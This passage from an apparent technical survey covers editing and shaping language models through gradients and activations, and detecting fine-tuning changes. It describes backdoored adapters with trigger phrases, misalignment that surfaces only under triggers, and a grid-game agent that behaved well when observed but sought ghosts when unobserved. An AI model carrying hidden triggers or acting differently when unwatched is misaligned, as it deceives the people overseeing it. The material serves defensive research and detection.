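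Low scores may partly reflect gaps in what such a small model knows, so Liu and colleagues built a second test around well-known places and other familiar entities. PropMEND correctly answered 64.0% of the follow-up questions when they resembled its training data, but only 17.7% in the hardest test with unfamiliar kinds of questions. It had learned to connect certain types of facts, but not to make new knowledge usable in general.

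Negated questions can expose another weakness. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) adds negations to the edited facts and test questions, and concludes that most of the apparent success of model editing comes from shortcuts that make the new answer likely regardless of meaning. The evidence comes from methods like ROME, which locate a fact in the weights and edit it there, but a learned editor could use the same shortcuts, and MEND's training doesn't include negated questions.

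### GradMetaNet

KnowledgeEditor and MEND each work with a single model, so they can rely on a fixed order of neurons. Gelberg and colleagues designed GradMetaNet for gradients from many separately trained networks, where the order of neurons is arbitrary. It also processes the gradients of many examples together, while MEND does so one by one.

Its input has two numbers per neuron for each example, the activation and the backpropagated signal. Our small network has seen two examples so far: the input (1, 1) with target (0.5, 0.5), and the input (1, 0) with target (1, 1). Its hidden neurons have these values:

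| | First example | Second example |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden neuron 1: activation, signal | 1, 0 | 2, 0.75 |
| Hidden neuron 2: activation, signal | 2, 0.5 | 1, 0.25 |

This form simplifies the symmetry because each pair in the table belongs to only one neuron, so reordering a layer just reorders its own rows. A weight between two hidden layers connects two neurons, so its place in the matrix depends on the order of both layers. The order of the examples is also arbitrary, and a good design should not depend on it.

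GradMetaNet processes this input in four steps.

1. It adds a label to every neuron. Hidden neurons get the number of their layer. Input and output neurons get individual labels, because their order has a fixed meaning. The labels let GradMetaNet treat all neurons as one set without mixing up the layers.
2. It updates the values of each neuron on each example, using those values, the neuron's sum over all examples, the example's sum over all neurons and the sum of everything. It multiplies each term by a learned matrix, adds them and applies a non-linear function. For the signal of hidden neuron 2 on the first example, and counting only the hidden layer, the four terms are 0.5, 0.75, 0.5 and 1.5. Several such layers follow one another.
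3. It pools the examples by adding up each neuron's values, which leaves one vector per neuron. More layers then exchange information between neurons.
4. It returns to the shape of the weights. For each weight, a small network reads the vectors of the two neurons that the weight connects and outputs one number. An ordinary gradient does something similar when it multiplies one neuron's signal by the other's activation, but here the rule is learned.

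Every step uses the same rule for all neurons in a hidden layer, so the result is equivariant. For tasks that need a single prediction about the whole network, a final sum over neurons replaces the last step.

The computation GradMetaNet needs grows with the number of neurons times the number of examples. GradMetaNet++, a version that needs more computation, replaces the sums with attention between neurons and between examples. For transformers, GradMetaNet treats each token as an example and keeps the order of the residual stream's entries the same in every block.

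### Why not use the average gradient?

Standard training averages the gradients of a batch, which loses information about curvature. For example, if a network has a single weight w and outputs wx, the derivative of its output with respect to w is x. The inputs 1 and −1 give derivatives of 1 and −1, while two inputs of 0 give two derivatives of 0. Both pairs of derivatives have a mean of 0, but the mean square is 1 for the first pair and 0 for the second.

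Curvature depends on the mean square. With the loss ½(wx − y)², the second derivative with respect to w is x², so the average curvature is 1 for the first pair of inputs and 0 for the second. Changing w alters both predictions for the first pair but neither for the second. An algorithm that uses only the average derivative can't distinguish the two cases.

Gelberg and colleagues prove that, because of this, no continuous function of the weights and the average gradient can closely approximate every output of certain useful algorithms. One is the natural gradient, which corrects a training step for curvature much as influence functions correct their comparisons. Another is a pruning score that estimates the harm from deleting a weight by multiplying the weight's square by the curvature. If w = 3, the scores for our two cases are 9 and 0, so any method that gives both the same number is off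 by at least 4.5 on one of them. The example in the paper's proof doubles every input, which also changes the average, but pairs like {1, −1} and {0, 0} still prove the result. The theorem concerns the worst case, so it doesn't show how much the lost information matters in ordinary training.

A second theorem shows that GradMetaNet is universal, meaning it can approximate, as closely as desired, any continuous function that respects the two symmetries, including the natural gradient. This holds if the inputs stay within a closed, bounded range and no two neurons in the same hidden layer have both the same total activation and the same total signal over the batch.

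Our example violates the second condition because the two hidden neurons have the same total activation (3) and the same total signal (0.75), although their values differ on each example. Such exact ties are very unlikely in real measurements, but where they occur, GradMetaNet can give the same output for two sets of gradients that are really different. Universality means that a suitable GradMetaNet exists, but training may not find it.

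### Experiments

The first experiment tested whether GradMetaNet can estimate curvature from few gradients. Gelberg and colleagues generated 3,000 random networks, each with one input, one output and two hidden layers of 32 neurons. GradMetaNet received each network's gradients at 128 input points and had to predict the curvature along every weight, measured at 1,024 other points.

The baseline estimate was the average of the squares of the 128 gradients. GradMetaNet improved on it by 13.7% and GradMetaNet++ by 26.3%. None of the other learned methods beat the baseline. These included weight-space networks that took the average gradient or all the full gradients as input, and versions of GradMetaNet that ignored either the symmetry of neurons or that of examples. Both symmetries therefore helped, at least with up to 2,000 training networks. But the networks being measured were untrained and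 had only about 1,150 weights each.

The second experiment used GradMetaNet in learned optimisers, which are networks that compute each training step in place of a fixed rule like Adam. One kind of optimiser applies the same small network to every weight separately, and the other is an equivariant weight-space network called UNF. The table shows how many times faster, in training steps, these optimisers matched the best test loss of a well-tuned Adam.

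| Training task | Per-weight optimiser | With GradMetaNet | UNF optimiser | With GradMetaNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST images | 1.27 | 1.44 | 1.16 | 1.51 |
| CIFAR-10 images | 2.32 | 4.63 | 2.64 | 4.26 |
| CIFAR-100 images | 1.79 | 3.15 | 1.58 | 2.85 |
| Small language model | 0.88 | 1.09 | 1.48 | 1.82 |

GradMetaNet reduced the number of steps in all eight comparisons, but each step took longer. On the language model, Adam took 108 steps per second and UNF with GradMetaNet took 66, so a 1.82-fold reduction in steps became about a 1.1-fold reduction in running time. On CIFAR-100, a 2.85-fold reduction in steps became about a 2.1-fold reduction in running time. Neither running-time figure includes the time spent training the optimiser itself, which took 50,000 steps.

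The tasks were also very small. The images were 8 by 8 pixels, and the language model had two blocks and a width of 32, with texts of eight tokens. Its best perplexity was about 700, compared with about 1,000 under Adam, so even the better model could barely predict text.

The third experiment edited networks that each store one image by mapping a pair of coordinates to a colour. The task was to change a network's weights so that a handwritten digit became thicker or a small photograph gained contrast. GradMetaNet computed features from gradients at 64 points and passed them to a weight-space network, which produced the weight change. The table gives the squared error of the edited images for one such weight-space network, ScaleGMN. Errors are in hundredths for digits and thousandths for photographs.

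| Input to ScaleGMN | Thicker digits | More contrast |
|---|---|---|
| Weights only | 1.99 | 5.23 |
| Weights and activations at sampled points | 1.92 | 3.87 |
| Weights and GradMetaNet's features | 1.70 | 3.69 |
| Weights and GradMetaNet++'s features | 1.60 | 3.00 |

The improvement over activations reached 22.5% for contrast. However, the comparison favours gradients, because they are computed using the finished picture as a target and so contain information about the correct result at 64 points. The activations describe only the original picture. A fairer baseline would also receive the target colours at those points.

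### What this means for language models

Of the work described here, only the model editors have changed the output of a useful language model. MEND and its successors do this directly, though later tests found weaknesses in them. GradMetaNet's one experiment with a language model measured how quickly a tiny model trained, not how it behaved afterwards. Gelberg and colleagues leave larger models to future work and note that the attention in GradMetaNet++ limits its use at scale.

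Editing one fixed language model doesn't require GradMetaNet's equivariance, but processing gradients together could still help. An editor that receives 100 corrections at once could learn to keep them from interfering with one another, which MEND can't do. An experiment could test this by giving both kinds of editor the same batch of corrections and comparing what the edited models write freely.

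Work from 2026 has so far developed the two lines separately. *HiEdit* continues MEND's approach for a single model. *Quasi-Equivariant Metanetworks* (Tran, Guérand and colleagues, 2026) loosens the strict symmetry rules so that a metanetwork can express more functions, but its metanetworks take weights as input, not gradients.

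## Can editing activations or gradients during training shape what a model learns?

Researchers can edit a model's activations or gradients during training. The finished model runs without these edits, but its weights differ from those ordinary training would have produced. Researchers usually do this to keep dangerous knowledge or a bad trait out of the model, or to confine it to weights they can later delete.

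### Gradient routing

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, control which weights each training example may change. For every example, a mask assigns a number m to each chosen neuron, and backpropagation multiplies the neuron's signal by it. With m = 1 the neuron trains normally, and with m = 0 the signal stops there. In code, this takes one line per layer, which replaces the layer's output a with

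m a + (1 − m) stop(a)

Here stop(a) has the same value as a, but backpropagation treats it as a constant. The two terms always add up to a, so the forward pass doesn't change.

Suppose we reserve the first hidden neuron in our small network for some topic, and the training example (1, 1) is about that topic. The signal at the hidden layer was (0, 0.5). The mask (1, 0) turns it into (0, 0), so this example no longer changes the second neuron's incoming weights. Examples about anything else get the mask (1, 1). After training, we delete the reserved neuron, which removes whatever the network stored only there.

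One experiment used a transformer with 303 million weights. During training, wherever the next word was "California", only the first entry of the residual stream passed the gradient back through the middle layers. After training, the words most closely tied to that entry included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", even though the gradients for those words had not been restricted. Adding a number to that entry made the model write about California.

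Cloud and colleagues call this spread to related words absorption. Their explanation is that once the reserved neurons do something useful for a topic, they also help to predict unlabelled text on that topic. This leaves less error for the other neurons to correct, so those neurons learn less about the topic. Absorption is the main reason to prefer routing over data filtering, which deletes the labelled texts but leaves the unlabelled ones in the training data.

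One experiment compared gradient routing with data filtering on children's stories, treating knowledge from stories about trees and forests as unwanted. When only some of these stories were labeled, routing removed more of the knowledge than filtering did, even after the model was retrained on 64 of them. However, routing also made the model worse at the other stories. When all the unwanted stories were labeled, filtering was the most resistant to retraining.

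In a larger test, Cloud and colleagues tried to remove knowledge of virology from a model with 700 million weights. They routed 20 words, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers, then deleted those neurons. They repaired the model with 32 training steps on ordinary web text, then tried to bring the knowledge back by training on two texts about hazardous biology. The table shows the loss at each stage.

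| Test text | Before deletion | After deletion | After repair and retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology | 2.596 | 4.283 | 2.778 |
| The same, leaving out the 20 routed words | 2.567 | 4.205 | 2.738 |
| Ordinary web text | 2.925 | 4.864 | 2.957 |

Deleting the neurons at first harmed predictions on ordinary text more than on biology. The selective effect appears only in the last column, where the loss is 0.182 higher for biology and 0.032 higher for ordinary text. This effect extends beyond the routed words, as expected from absorption, but it is small. An increase of 0.182 means the model gives the correct next token about 17% less probability on average.

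Routing can also separate behaviours. In a simple grid game, an agent could walk to a diamond or a ghost, and the researchers often couldn't observe which one it had reached. An agent trained with ordinary rewards learned to avoid ghosts when observed and to seek nearby ones when unobserved. Cloud and colleagues gave the agent two modules, and let each observed episode update only the module for the square the agent had reached. When only the diamond module controlled the agent, it did about as well with 5% of episodes observed as the other methods did with 30%. The method requires an agent that still works with one module switched off, which may not be possible in more complicated settings.

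### Mislabelled data and relearning

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) extends masking to weights that the original masks left unprotected. In the small network, masking the hidden signal protected the second neuron's incoming weights, but the gradient of W still had rows (0.5, 1) and (−1, −2). The second column of this gradient changes how the network uses the second neuron, so knowledge can leak in that way. The paper's method, selective gradient masking (SGTM), computes all gradients normally, then sets those outside the reserved part to zero. The gradient of W then has rows (0.5, 0) and (−1, 0).

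SGTM treats training texts in three ways, depending on their label:

| Label | Forward pass | Weights that change |
|---|---|---|
| Unwanted topic | normal | reserved weights only |
| Clearly another topic | without the reserved weights | all other weights |
| Uncertain | normal | all weights |

Leaving out the reserved weights on some texts prepares the model for their deletion.

To test the effect of mislabelling, Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 64 million weights on English and Spanish stories, then tried to remove its knowledge of Spanish. They hid the labels of a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, so the leakage into the remaining weights was equivalent to less than 1% of the unlabelled text. Leakage stayed below 2% with up to 40%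 of the labels missing, and it was lower in larger models. Gradients from unlabelled Spanish text mainly changed the reserved weights, which is direct evidence of absorption.

In a more realistic test, the researchers used SGTM to remove knowledge of biology from a model with 254 million weights trained on Wikipedia. They compared it with two filters, one that left out the biology articles and a stricter one that also left out medicine, chemistry and earth science. SGTM removed more biology than either filter and preserved more knowledge of the neighbouring subjects than the strict one. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on biology until it matched the biology performance of a model trained on everything.

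| Method | Biology tokens needed to relearn |
|---|---|
| RMU, which scrambles a finished model's activations on the topic | 13 million |
| Filtering biology | 85 million |
| Filtering biology and related subjects | 92 million |
| SGTM | 92 million |

SGTM is far more durable than RMU but barely more durable than filtering. It works with less accurate labels than filtering and removes less of the related knowledge, but it needs about 5 to 6% more compute to reach the same loss on general text. Shilov and colleagues measured only prediction loss in small models, and they expect that a user could still supply the missing knowledge in a prompt. One training run gives a developer two models, one without the reserved weights and one with them, which can go to trusted users such as medical researchers.

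### Concept ablation fine-tuning

Deleting neurons can remove a body of knowledge, but a trait such as malice can spread through a model from training data on a narrow subject. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that is fine-tuned on code with hidden security flaws and then suggests self-harm in reply to an everyday question.

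In 2025 Helena Casademunt and colleagues proposed concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), which removes chosen directions from the residual stream during fine-tuning. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, describe the procedure. It starts by fine-tuning the model once without protection and recording how its activations change. PCA or a sparse autoencoder then breaks the changes into candidate directions. A person or a language model reads the texts that activate each candidate most strongly and selects those that represent the unwanted concept. Fine-tuning then starts again from the original model, with this edit at several layers:

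h′ = h − QQᵀh

This removes several directions at once, in the same way that steering removes one. The columns of Q are perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span the unwanted concept. Because the edit is part of the network during training, backpropagation applies the same projection to the signal. With the single direction (1, 0), a signal of (0.5, −1) becomes (0, −1). Earlier layers therefore get no signal along the removed direction through the edited stream. The projection is turned off after fine-tuning.

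*Learning from Negative Examples* (2025) compares removing features during training with removing them afterwards. The model had learned a behaviour from training texts that warned against it. Setting four related features to zero while the model generated text left the behaviour in 88% of outputs. Fine-tuning with those features fixed at zero reduced it to 0%, with a modest loss in coding ability. The paper concludes that the behaviour was spread over many pathways, so blocking a few had no effect until training changed the weights. Additional fine-tuning can weaken a behaviour by itself, so the fair comparison is with the same fine-tuning without the features set to zero.

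### Persona vectors

Someone has to interpret candidate directions to find the ones CAFT uses. In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues proposed a more automatic method that needs only a plain-language description of a character trait, such as evil, sycophancy or a tendency to hallucinate. The method produces a direction for that trait, called a persona vector.

To compute a persona vector, a language model first writes pairs of opposite system prompts, for example "evil" and "helpful", and a set of questions likely to bring out the trait. The model under study answers every question under both prompts. A judge model scores the answers and keeps only those where the first prompt produced the trait and the second didn't. Activations are averaged over all the tokens of each answer, and the persona vector v at each layer is the difference between the means of the two sets of answers. Riché and colleagues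 followed this procedure with five pairs of prompts, 50 questions and ten answers per question under each prompt. The filtering ensures that the answers themselves differ in the trait, which avoids one weakness of Zou and colleagues' honesty vector, whose training statements were the same under both instructions. But the prompts differ too, so the vector may still contain some trace of the instruction.

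To track a trait during fine-tuning, researchers can record a model's average activations on a fixed set of questions before and after training, then project the change onto the trait's persona vector v. If v points along (1, 0) and the average moves from (1, 1) to (1.5, 3), the trait score rises by 0.5. The larger change in the second coordinate doesn't affect the score because it is perpendicular to v. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists this kind of monitoring among the main uses of persona vectors.

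Measuring a model's activations during training can reveal changes that are invisible in the training data. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) studies a "student" model fine-tuned on number sequences from a "teacher" model whose system prompt gave it a trait. The student's activations shifted steadily towards the teacher's trait direction during the first 1,000 steps. When the teacher had a neutral prompt, the similarity to the trait direction stayed at about 0.1.

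Tracking a direction during training assumes that it keeps its meaning as the weights change. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) supports this assumption over a much longer period than fine-tuning. Vectors extracted early in pretraining still steered the same traits in the finished chat model, although the directions continued to develop for a while.

The same vector can screen data before any training. For each example, one runs the original model on the prompt with the given answer and again with the model's own answer, then projects the difference in average activation onto v. Suppose the average activation is (2.4, 1) for the given answer and (0.9, 3) for the model's own. The score is 2.4 − 0.9 = 1.5, which suggests that training on this example would strengthen the trait. The subtraction matters because some prompts, such as a question about a crime, could raise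 the projection whatever the answer.

Such screening needs no gradients, unlike influence-based data selection. But it measures how strongly an answer expresses a trait, not how training on that answer would affect the model. These can differ, as Dixon and colleagues showed with their toxicity rankings.

### Steering towards a trait to avoid learning it

Steering a finished model away from a trait requires subtracting the trait's persona vector every time the model is used. Chen and colleagues also proposed preventative steering, which instead adds the vector to the residual stream on every training example during fine-tuning, so that the model already shows the trait while it trains. The vector is no longer added once fine-tuning ends.

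A model with a single number shows why this can work. Let h be the amount of the trait that the network produces itself and s the amount that steering adds. The training texts show the trait at level 1, so the loss is

L = (h + s − 1)² / 2

and its gradient with respect to h is h + s − 1. The network starts at h = 0. Without steering, the gradient is −1, and a step with a learning rate of 0.1 raises h to 0.1. With s = 0.8, the gradient is only −0.2, and the same step raises h to 0.02.

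| Steering s during training | Gradient at h = 0 | h after one step | h after long training |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.8 | −1.8 | 0.18 | 1.8 |
| 0 | −1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 0.8 | −0.2 | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | −0.05 | −0.5 |

The last column gives the trait that remains once steering stops. Even with unlimited training, h only reaches 0.2 when s = 0.8, so steering limits how much of the trait the network learns as well as slowing the learning down. Steering away from the trait during training makes the network learn more of it, because the network has to offset the steering to match the texts. If s is greater than 1, training pushes the network away from the trait. The formula therefore fits both accounts of the method in the literature. Riché and colleagues say steering relieves the pressure to learn the trait, and Kaczér and colleagues say it forces the weights to compensate in the opposite direction.

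CAFT instead removes the pressure by setting the component along the unwanted direction to zero for every value of h. The loss then no longer depends on h, so the gradient with respect to h is zero.

A constant steering vector, like a bias, adds the same amount for every input, so it can't supply a difference between inputs. Suppose, in the same example, that half the training texts show the trait at level 0.5 and half at level 1.5. With s = 1, the gradients at h = 0 are 0.5 and −0.5, which cancel on average. But a network that can tell the two kinds of text apart will learn h = −0.5 for the first and h = 0.5 for the second. When steering stops, the network still shows the trait on inputs of the second kind.

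### Blocking a trait without blocking the lesson

A method that prevents all learning would also prevent bad traits, so a useful test must also measure whether the model learns what it should. Kaczér and colleagues compared several defences on models fine-tuned on flawed code and on bad legal, medical and security advice. They checked whether each defence stopped misalignment from spreading, whether the model could still learn harmless tasks, and whether it still learned the narrow behaviour in the data, a behaviour they treat as relatively harmless.

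| Defence | Stops the spread | Learns harmless tasks | Learns the narrow behaviour | Stays coherent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty for changing the output probabilities | yes | partly | no | yes |
| Preventative steering with an evil vector | yes | partly | partly | yes |
| Inoculation prompt | yes | partly | partly | yes |
| Random harmless examples added | partly | yes | yes | no |
| Selected harmless examples added | yes | yes | yes | yes |

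Inoculation prompting is the verbal counterpart of preventative steering. The developer trains the model with a system prompt to be evil, then removes the prompt after training.

Preventative steering worked very well in supervised fine-tuning, but in reinforcement learning it could stop the model from learning the task at all. A likely reason is that the model learns from fixed texts in supervised fine-tuning but from its own answers in reinforcement learning. A model steered towards evil may earn rewards too rarely to learn the task.

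The defence that did best adds harmless answers to the training data and edits neither activations nor gradients. It chooses answers that several misaligned models predict much less well than an aligned model does. An answer's score is the difference between the misaligned and aligned models' losses, divided by the aligned model's loss, so losses of 3 and 2 give a score of about 0.5. Kaczér and colleagues also excluded refusals because they made the model's answers to ordinary questions less coherent.

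Riché and colleagues ran a harder test, in which the training data show a wanted and an unwanted trait together and the model can generalise both. In one of their nine setups, the training texts were reckless advice on extreme sports, translated into French. The model was meant to learn to answer in French everywhere without becoming generally misaligned. Averaged over all nine setups, inoculation prompts and preventative steering offered the best compromises, among the existing methods, between learning the wanted trait and avoiding the unwanted one. CAFT did worse, but they tested an adapted version that took its directions from a separate model trained on the unwanted trait rather than from a first fine-tuning run on the actual task.

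Inoculation prompts did poorly in three setups where a prompt couldn't reliably bring out the unwanted trait before training. In one of them, the trait was writing in a cipher that the model didn't know. Preventative steering worked in two of the three setups.

The new method in this paper replaces the steering vector with a LoRA adapter. Riché and colleagues first train the adapter on the unwanted trait alone, using unrelated texts. They then attach it to the model, freeze it, and train a second adapter on the real task. After training, they discard the first adapter. This suppressed unwanted traits more strongly than preventative steering, but the model also kept somewhat less of the wanted ones. A version with a gate, which learns when to apply the frozen adapter, kept about as much of the wanted traits as preventative steering and still suppressed more of the unwanted ones. The differences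 between the best methods are uncertain, because results varied widely between setups.

Their control experiments support the explanation in our one-number example. In most setups, attaching the adapter lowered the loss at the start of training, as expected if the adapter supplies part of the trait. A random adapter of the same size did not protect against the unwanted trait. An adapter for an unrelated trait reduced the unwanted trait somewhat, but it also reduced the wanted one, so part of the effect comes simply from changing the conditions between training and use.

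### Can the trait return or be learned elsewhere?

In November 2026, Tang, Murillo and colleagues reported a much less encouraging result in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*. They fine-tuned three models on examples of sycophancy or hallucination, which raised the trait to between 89% and 100%. They then repeated the training with preventative steering at strengths up to 3. The table shows percentages measured after steering stopped. The last two columns give the share of harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark that the model answered.

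| Model and trait | Trait after training at strength 3 | Harmful requests answered, no steering | Harmful requests answered, strength 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, sycophancy | 27.9 | 8.2 | 11.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, hallucination | 94.6 | 61.0 | 22.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, sycophancy | 59.8 | 20 | 14 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, hallucination | 77.3 | 72.3 | 4.4 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, sycophancy | 76.4 | 48 | 48 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, hallucination | 70.0 | 91.2 | 6.3 |

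In five of the six cases, the models learned most of the trait anyway. Steering during the hallucination training changed refusal far more than it changed hallucination. Without steering, this training weakened refusal, so steering may mostly have prevented that damage. Even with steering, the two Qwen models complied with roughly 25 to 43% of another set of unsafe prompts. General knowledge and coherence hardly changed, so a developer who checked only those would have missed the remaining trait and the changes in safety. Each result comes from a single training run.

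There are at least three possible reasons so much of the trait was left. The vector may have been too weak, which in our example would mean a small s. It may also have supplied only the average level of the trait, leaving the model to learn when to show it. Or the model may have learned the trait along other directions or in later layers. Measuring the finished model's activations along the persona vector would help distinguish these explanations. If the model shows the trait but its projection onto the vector stays low, it has probably learned the trait elsewhere.

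Training can get around a removed direction by learning to write the same feature to a different one. Suppose a network writes a feature x = 1 to the first of two coordinates, giving the activations (1, 0), and its output is their sum, which matches the target of 1. If we remove the first coordinate, the output falls to 0 and the loss rises to 0.5. The weight that would write x to the second coordinate now has a gradient of −1, so gradient descent increases it until the activations are (0, 1) and the loss is zero again. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) analyses this effect in a two-layer linear network. As a remedy, it considers recomputing the directions during training so that the projection also removes the new ones.

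*Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) deliberately uses the same effect. It finds a model's refusal direction, removes it at every layer while training on harmful prompts, then repeats the process, removing all the directions found so far. Each round encourages the model to develop another, independent way to refuse. Something similar may have happened when Glass and colleagues' edited models regained refusal after fine-tuning. They didn't reapply the steering afterwards, which would have tested whether the recovered refusal still depended on the old direction.

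A trait can also stay hidden until something in the prompt triggers it. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) finds that common remedies, including inoculation prompts, can leave misalignment that appears only when the prompt contains such a trigger. In a small experiment it cites, the prompts that best prevented misalignment were also the strongest triggers when reused. Riché and colleagues found that even the opposite instruction, "You are not a malicious, evil assistant", could bring the trait back after inoculation prompting. Their basic adapter method left no new triggers in the three main setups, but the gated versions left a few.

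For preventative steering, the obvious trigger is the vector itself. In our example, a network trained with s = 0.8 ends at h = 0.2, and adding the vector again raises the trait to its full value of 1. Adding the same vector to the original network would have given 0.8, so in this simple case most of the returning trait comes from the vector rather than from the training. An ordinary user can't add a vector, but a prompt might move the activations in the same direction.

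Good traits, by contrast, may not spread far enough. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, who worked with Chen on persona vectors, writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Lindsey reports that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. A model that passes a test resembling its training data may therefore behave differently elsewhere, whether the training was meant to instil a trait or to keep one out.

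## What can each kind of data reveal about how a model was fine-tuned?

People who download a fine-tuned model often don't know what data it was fine-tuned on, because its publisher may keep the data secret or describe it incompletely. If the original model is also public, they can compare the two. Researchers have compared models this way using weights, activations and gradients, mostly to find out what the model was fine-tuned to do.

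### Many factor pairs, one update

Many people share fine-tuned models as LoRA adapters, which store the change to each weight matrix as two thin matrices, B and A. Putterman, Lim and colleagues (2024), in *Learning on LoRAs*, trained networks to predict properties of a fine-tuned model from these matrices. The difficulty is that many pairs give the same update. For any invertible r × r matrix R,

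(BR)(R⁻¹A) = BA

Suppose r = 1, B is the column (1, 2) and A is the row (3, 0). Their product has rows (3, 0) and (6, 0). If we double B and halve A, the stored numbers change but the product stays the same. With a higher rank, R can also mix the columns of B, so infinitely many pairs give the same product. The order of neurons adds no further ambiguity, because all the adapters modify the same original model.

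The researchers' main design, GL-net, multiplies B from the left by a learned matrix P and A from the right by a learned matrix Q. It then multiplies the results together, which cancels R:

(PBR)(R⁻¹AQ) = PBAQ

With P = (1, 1) and Q the column (1, 0), the original pair gives 3 × 3 = 9, and the rescaled pair gives 6 × 1.5 = 9. GL-net uses P and Q to shrink each update to about 32 × 32 numbers, which it feeds into an ordinary network, so it never has to compute the much larger full product BA.

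To test this, Putterman and colleagues trained 3,900 adapters for the image generator Stable Diffusion, each on photos of one celebrity, and another 2,046, each on pictures of up to ten classes of object. They also trained 2,000 adapters for the language model Qwen2 1.5B on science questions, using a random selection of 19 sources for each. The table shows the accuracy of four designs in percent.

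| Input to the predictor | Celebrity's attributes, such as facial hair | Which object classes | How many classes | Which text sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B and A as they are | 72.4 | 49.6 | 20.9 | 51.6 |
| Singular values of BA | 77.3 | 65.6 | 73.1 | 55.1 |
| Full product BA | 89.1 | 88.9 | 31.6 | 62.5 |
| GL-net | 91.3 | 90.4 | 46.8 | 60.5 |

Singular values measure how large an update is along its main directions, but not what those directions are. For example, changing the sign of B reverses the update but leaves its singular values unchanged. Singular values are the best guide to how much data the model was fine-tuned on, though they reveal little about what the data contained.

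The text results are much weaker than the image results. No design reliably identified which sources a language model had trained on, perhaps because the sources all supplied similar questions. Predicting a model's accuracy on a science test was far easier. GL-net's predictions explained 98.7% of the variation in accuracy, but singular values alone explained 98.3%, so the size of the update contains most of that information.

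### Signs of a backdoor

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a rare word. Testing a model's answers will miss the backdoor unless a test includes the trigger, but the weights always contain it.

In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) described each adapter by 20 numbers, five for each attention matrix at one layer. The numbers measure the size of the update, how far one singular value dominates the others, and how extreme the individual entries are. A backdoor that follows a simple rule, such as writing "HACKED" after the token "cf", may need only one strong direction. For each of three language models, they fitted a logistic regression to 400 clean and 100 backdoored adapters, and it classified all 100 test adapters correctly.

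The test was fairly easy, because the backdoors used the same two triggers as the training examples and nobody had tried to disguise them. The best statistic may also vary between collections of adapters. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), simple measures of size separated clean from backdoored adapters perfectly, but in Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues' experiments, the size of the update was the weakest of the five measures, with an average AUROC of only 0.57 to 0.61. A detector fitted to one collection may therefore fail on adapters trained differently.

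Moderators also want to know what an image adapter depicts. *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (2026) uses the leading singular direction of the update to recognise the adapter's subject, even when it is hidden behind a trigger. The method can screen for adapters that produce child sexual abuse material, and it requires neither generating images nor training the detector on such material. It was competitive with probing activations, which requires running the model.

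Singular directions can also help to monitor and steer a fine-tuned model while it is in use. *Watch the Weights* (2025) does this by treating the top singular vectors of the weight change at every layer as directions in activation space. The method needs no examples of the behaviour in question.

### Turning a weight change into text

A statistical warning doesn't show what the fine-tuning did or whether the customer asked for the change. In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, Bulut (2026) therefore had a language model review a one-page summary of the weight change and a short description of what the fine-tuning was supposed to do. The reviewed models were versions of Gemma 3 270M that wrote code. In the main backdoor, a trigger phrase made the code send its web requests to an address ending in "invalid" instead of "test".

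A script wrote the summary without running any text through the models. For part of it, the script passed the embedding of a token such as "test" through the last MLP, once with the original weights and once with the fine-tuned ones. It then applied the unembedding matrix to the difference between the outputs. In one backdoored model, this showed that fine-tuning favoured "invalid" where the model was about to write "test". None of 22 clean fine-tunes had the same change.

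The reviewer flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models and 7 of 320 clean ones, and it described the change correctly in all 40. When Bulut deleted the lines that revealed the backdoor, the reviewer flagged none of the 47, and when the description permitted the new address, it flagged only one. But a simple script that looked for new words at the relevant places did almost as well, and the difference was not statistically significant. The reviewer also missed most backdoors of other kinds, including all 12 that changed a single character of the address.

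Running the models worked better. The same reviewer flagged 46 of the 47 from a summary of how the two models' output probabilities differed on six example tasks. The gap was much larger for LoRA adapters, where the reviewer found 41 of 48 backdoors from the outputs and none from the weights. These adapters changed only attention matrices, so the part of the weight summary based on the last MLP was empty. The failure is therefore stronger evidence against this summary than against adapter weights in general.

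### Asking the model what changed

Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, trained models to describe their own weight changes. They made 4,760 adapters. Each gave the model a favourite topic, such as basketball, that it mentioned only if the prompt began with a secret code. They then trained one more adapter on 4,660 of these modified models. With this adapter attached, a model should answer the question "What topic were you trained on?" correctly, even when the prompt doesn't contain the code.

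On the 100 held-out cases, Qwen3 4B's answers averaged 4.76 on a scale from 1 to 5. Without the extra adapter, its answers to the same question scored 1.21, and guesses of the topic based on its answers to 20 ordinary questions scored 1.38. The method also worked when an invisible character replaced the code as the trigger.

The method had two limits. First, adapters transferred poorly between tasks. One trained to name hidden topics scored only 1.25 when asked to summarise the news stories other models had been fine-tuned on, and one trained on the news task scored 1.22 at naming hidden topics. Second, when Goel and colleagues trained the adapter to report the secret code instead of the topic, it got none of 100 codes right in any of five models. They suggest that recognising a code is easier than working out which code the model would recognise, much as a computer can check a password against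 a scrambled copy but can't unscramble it.

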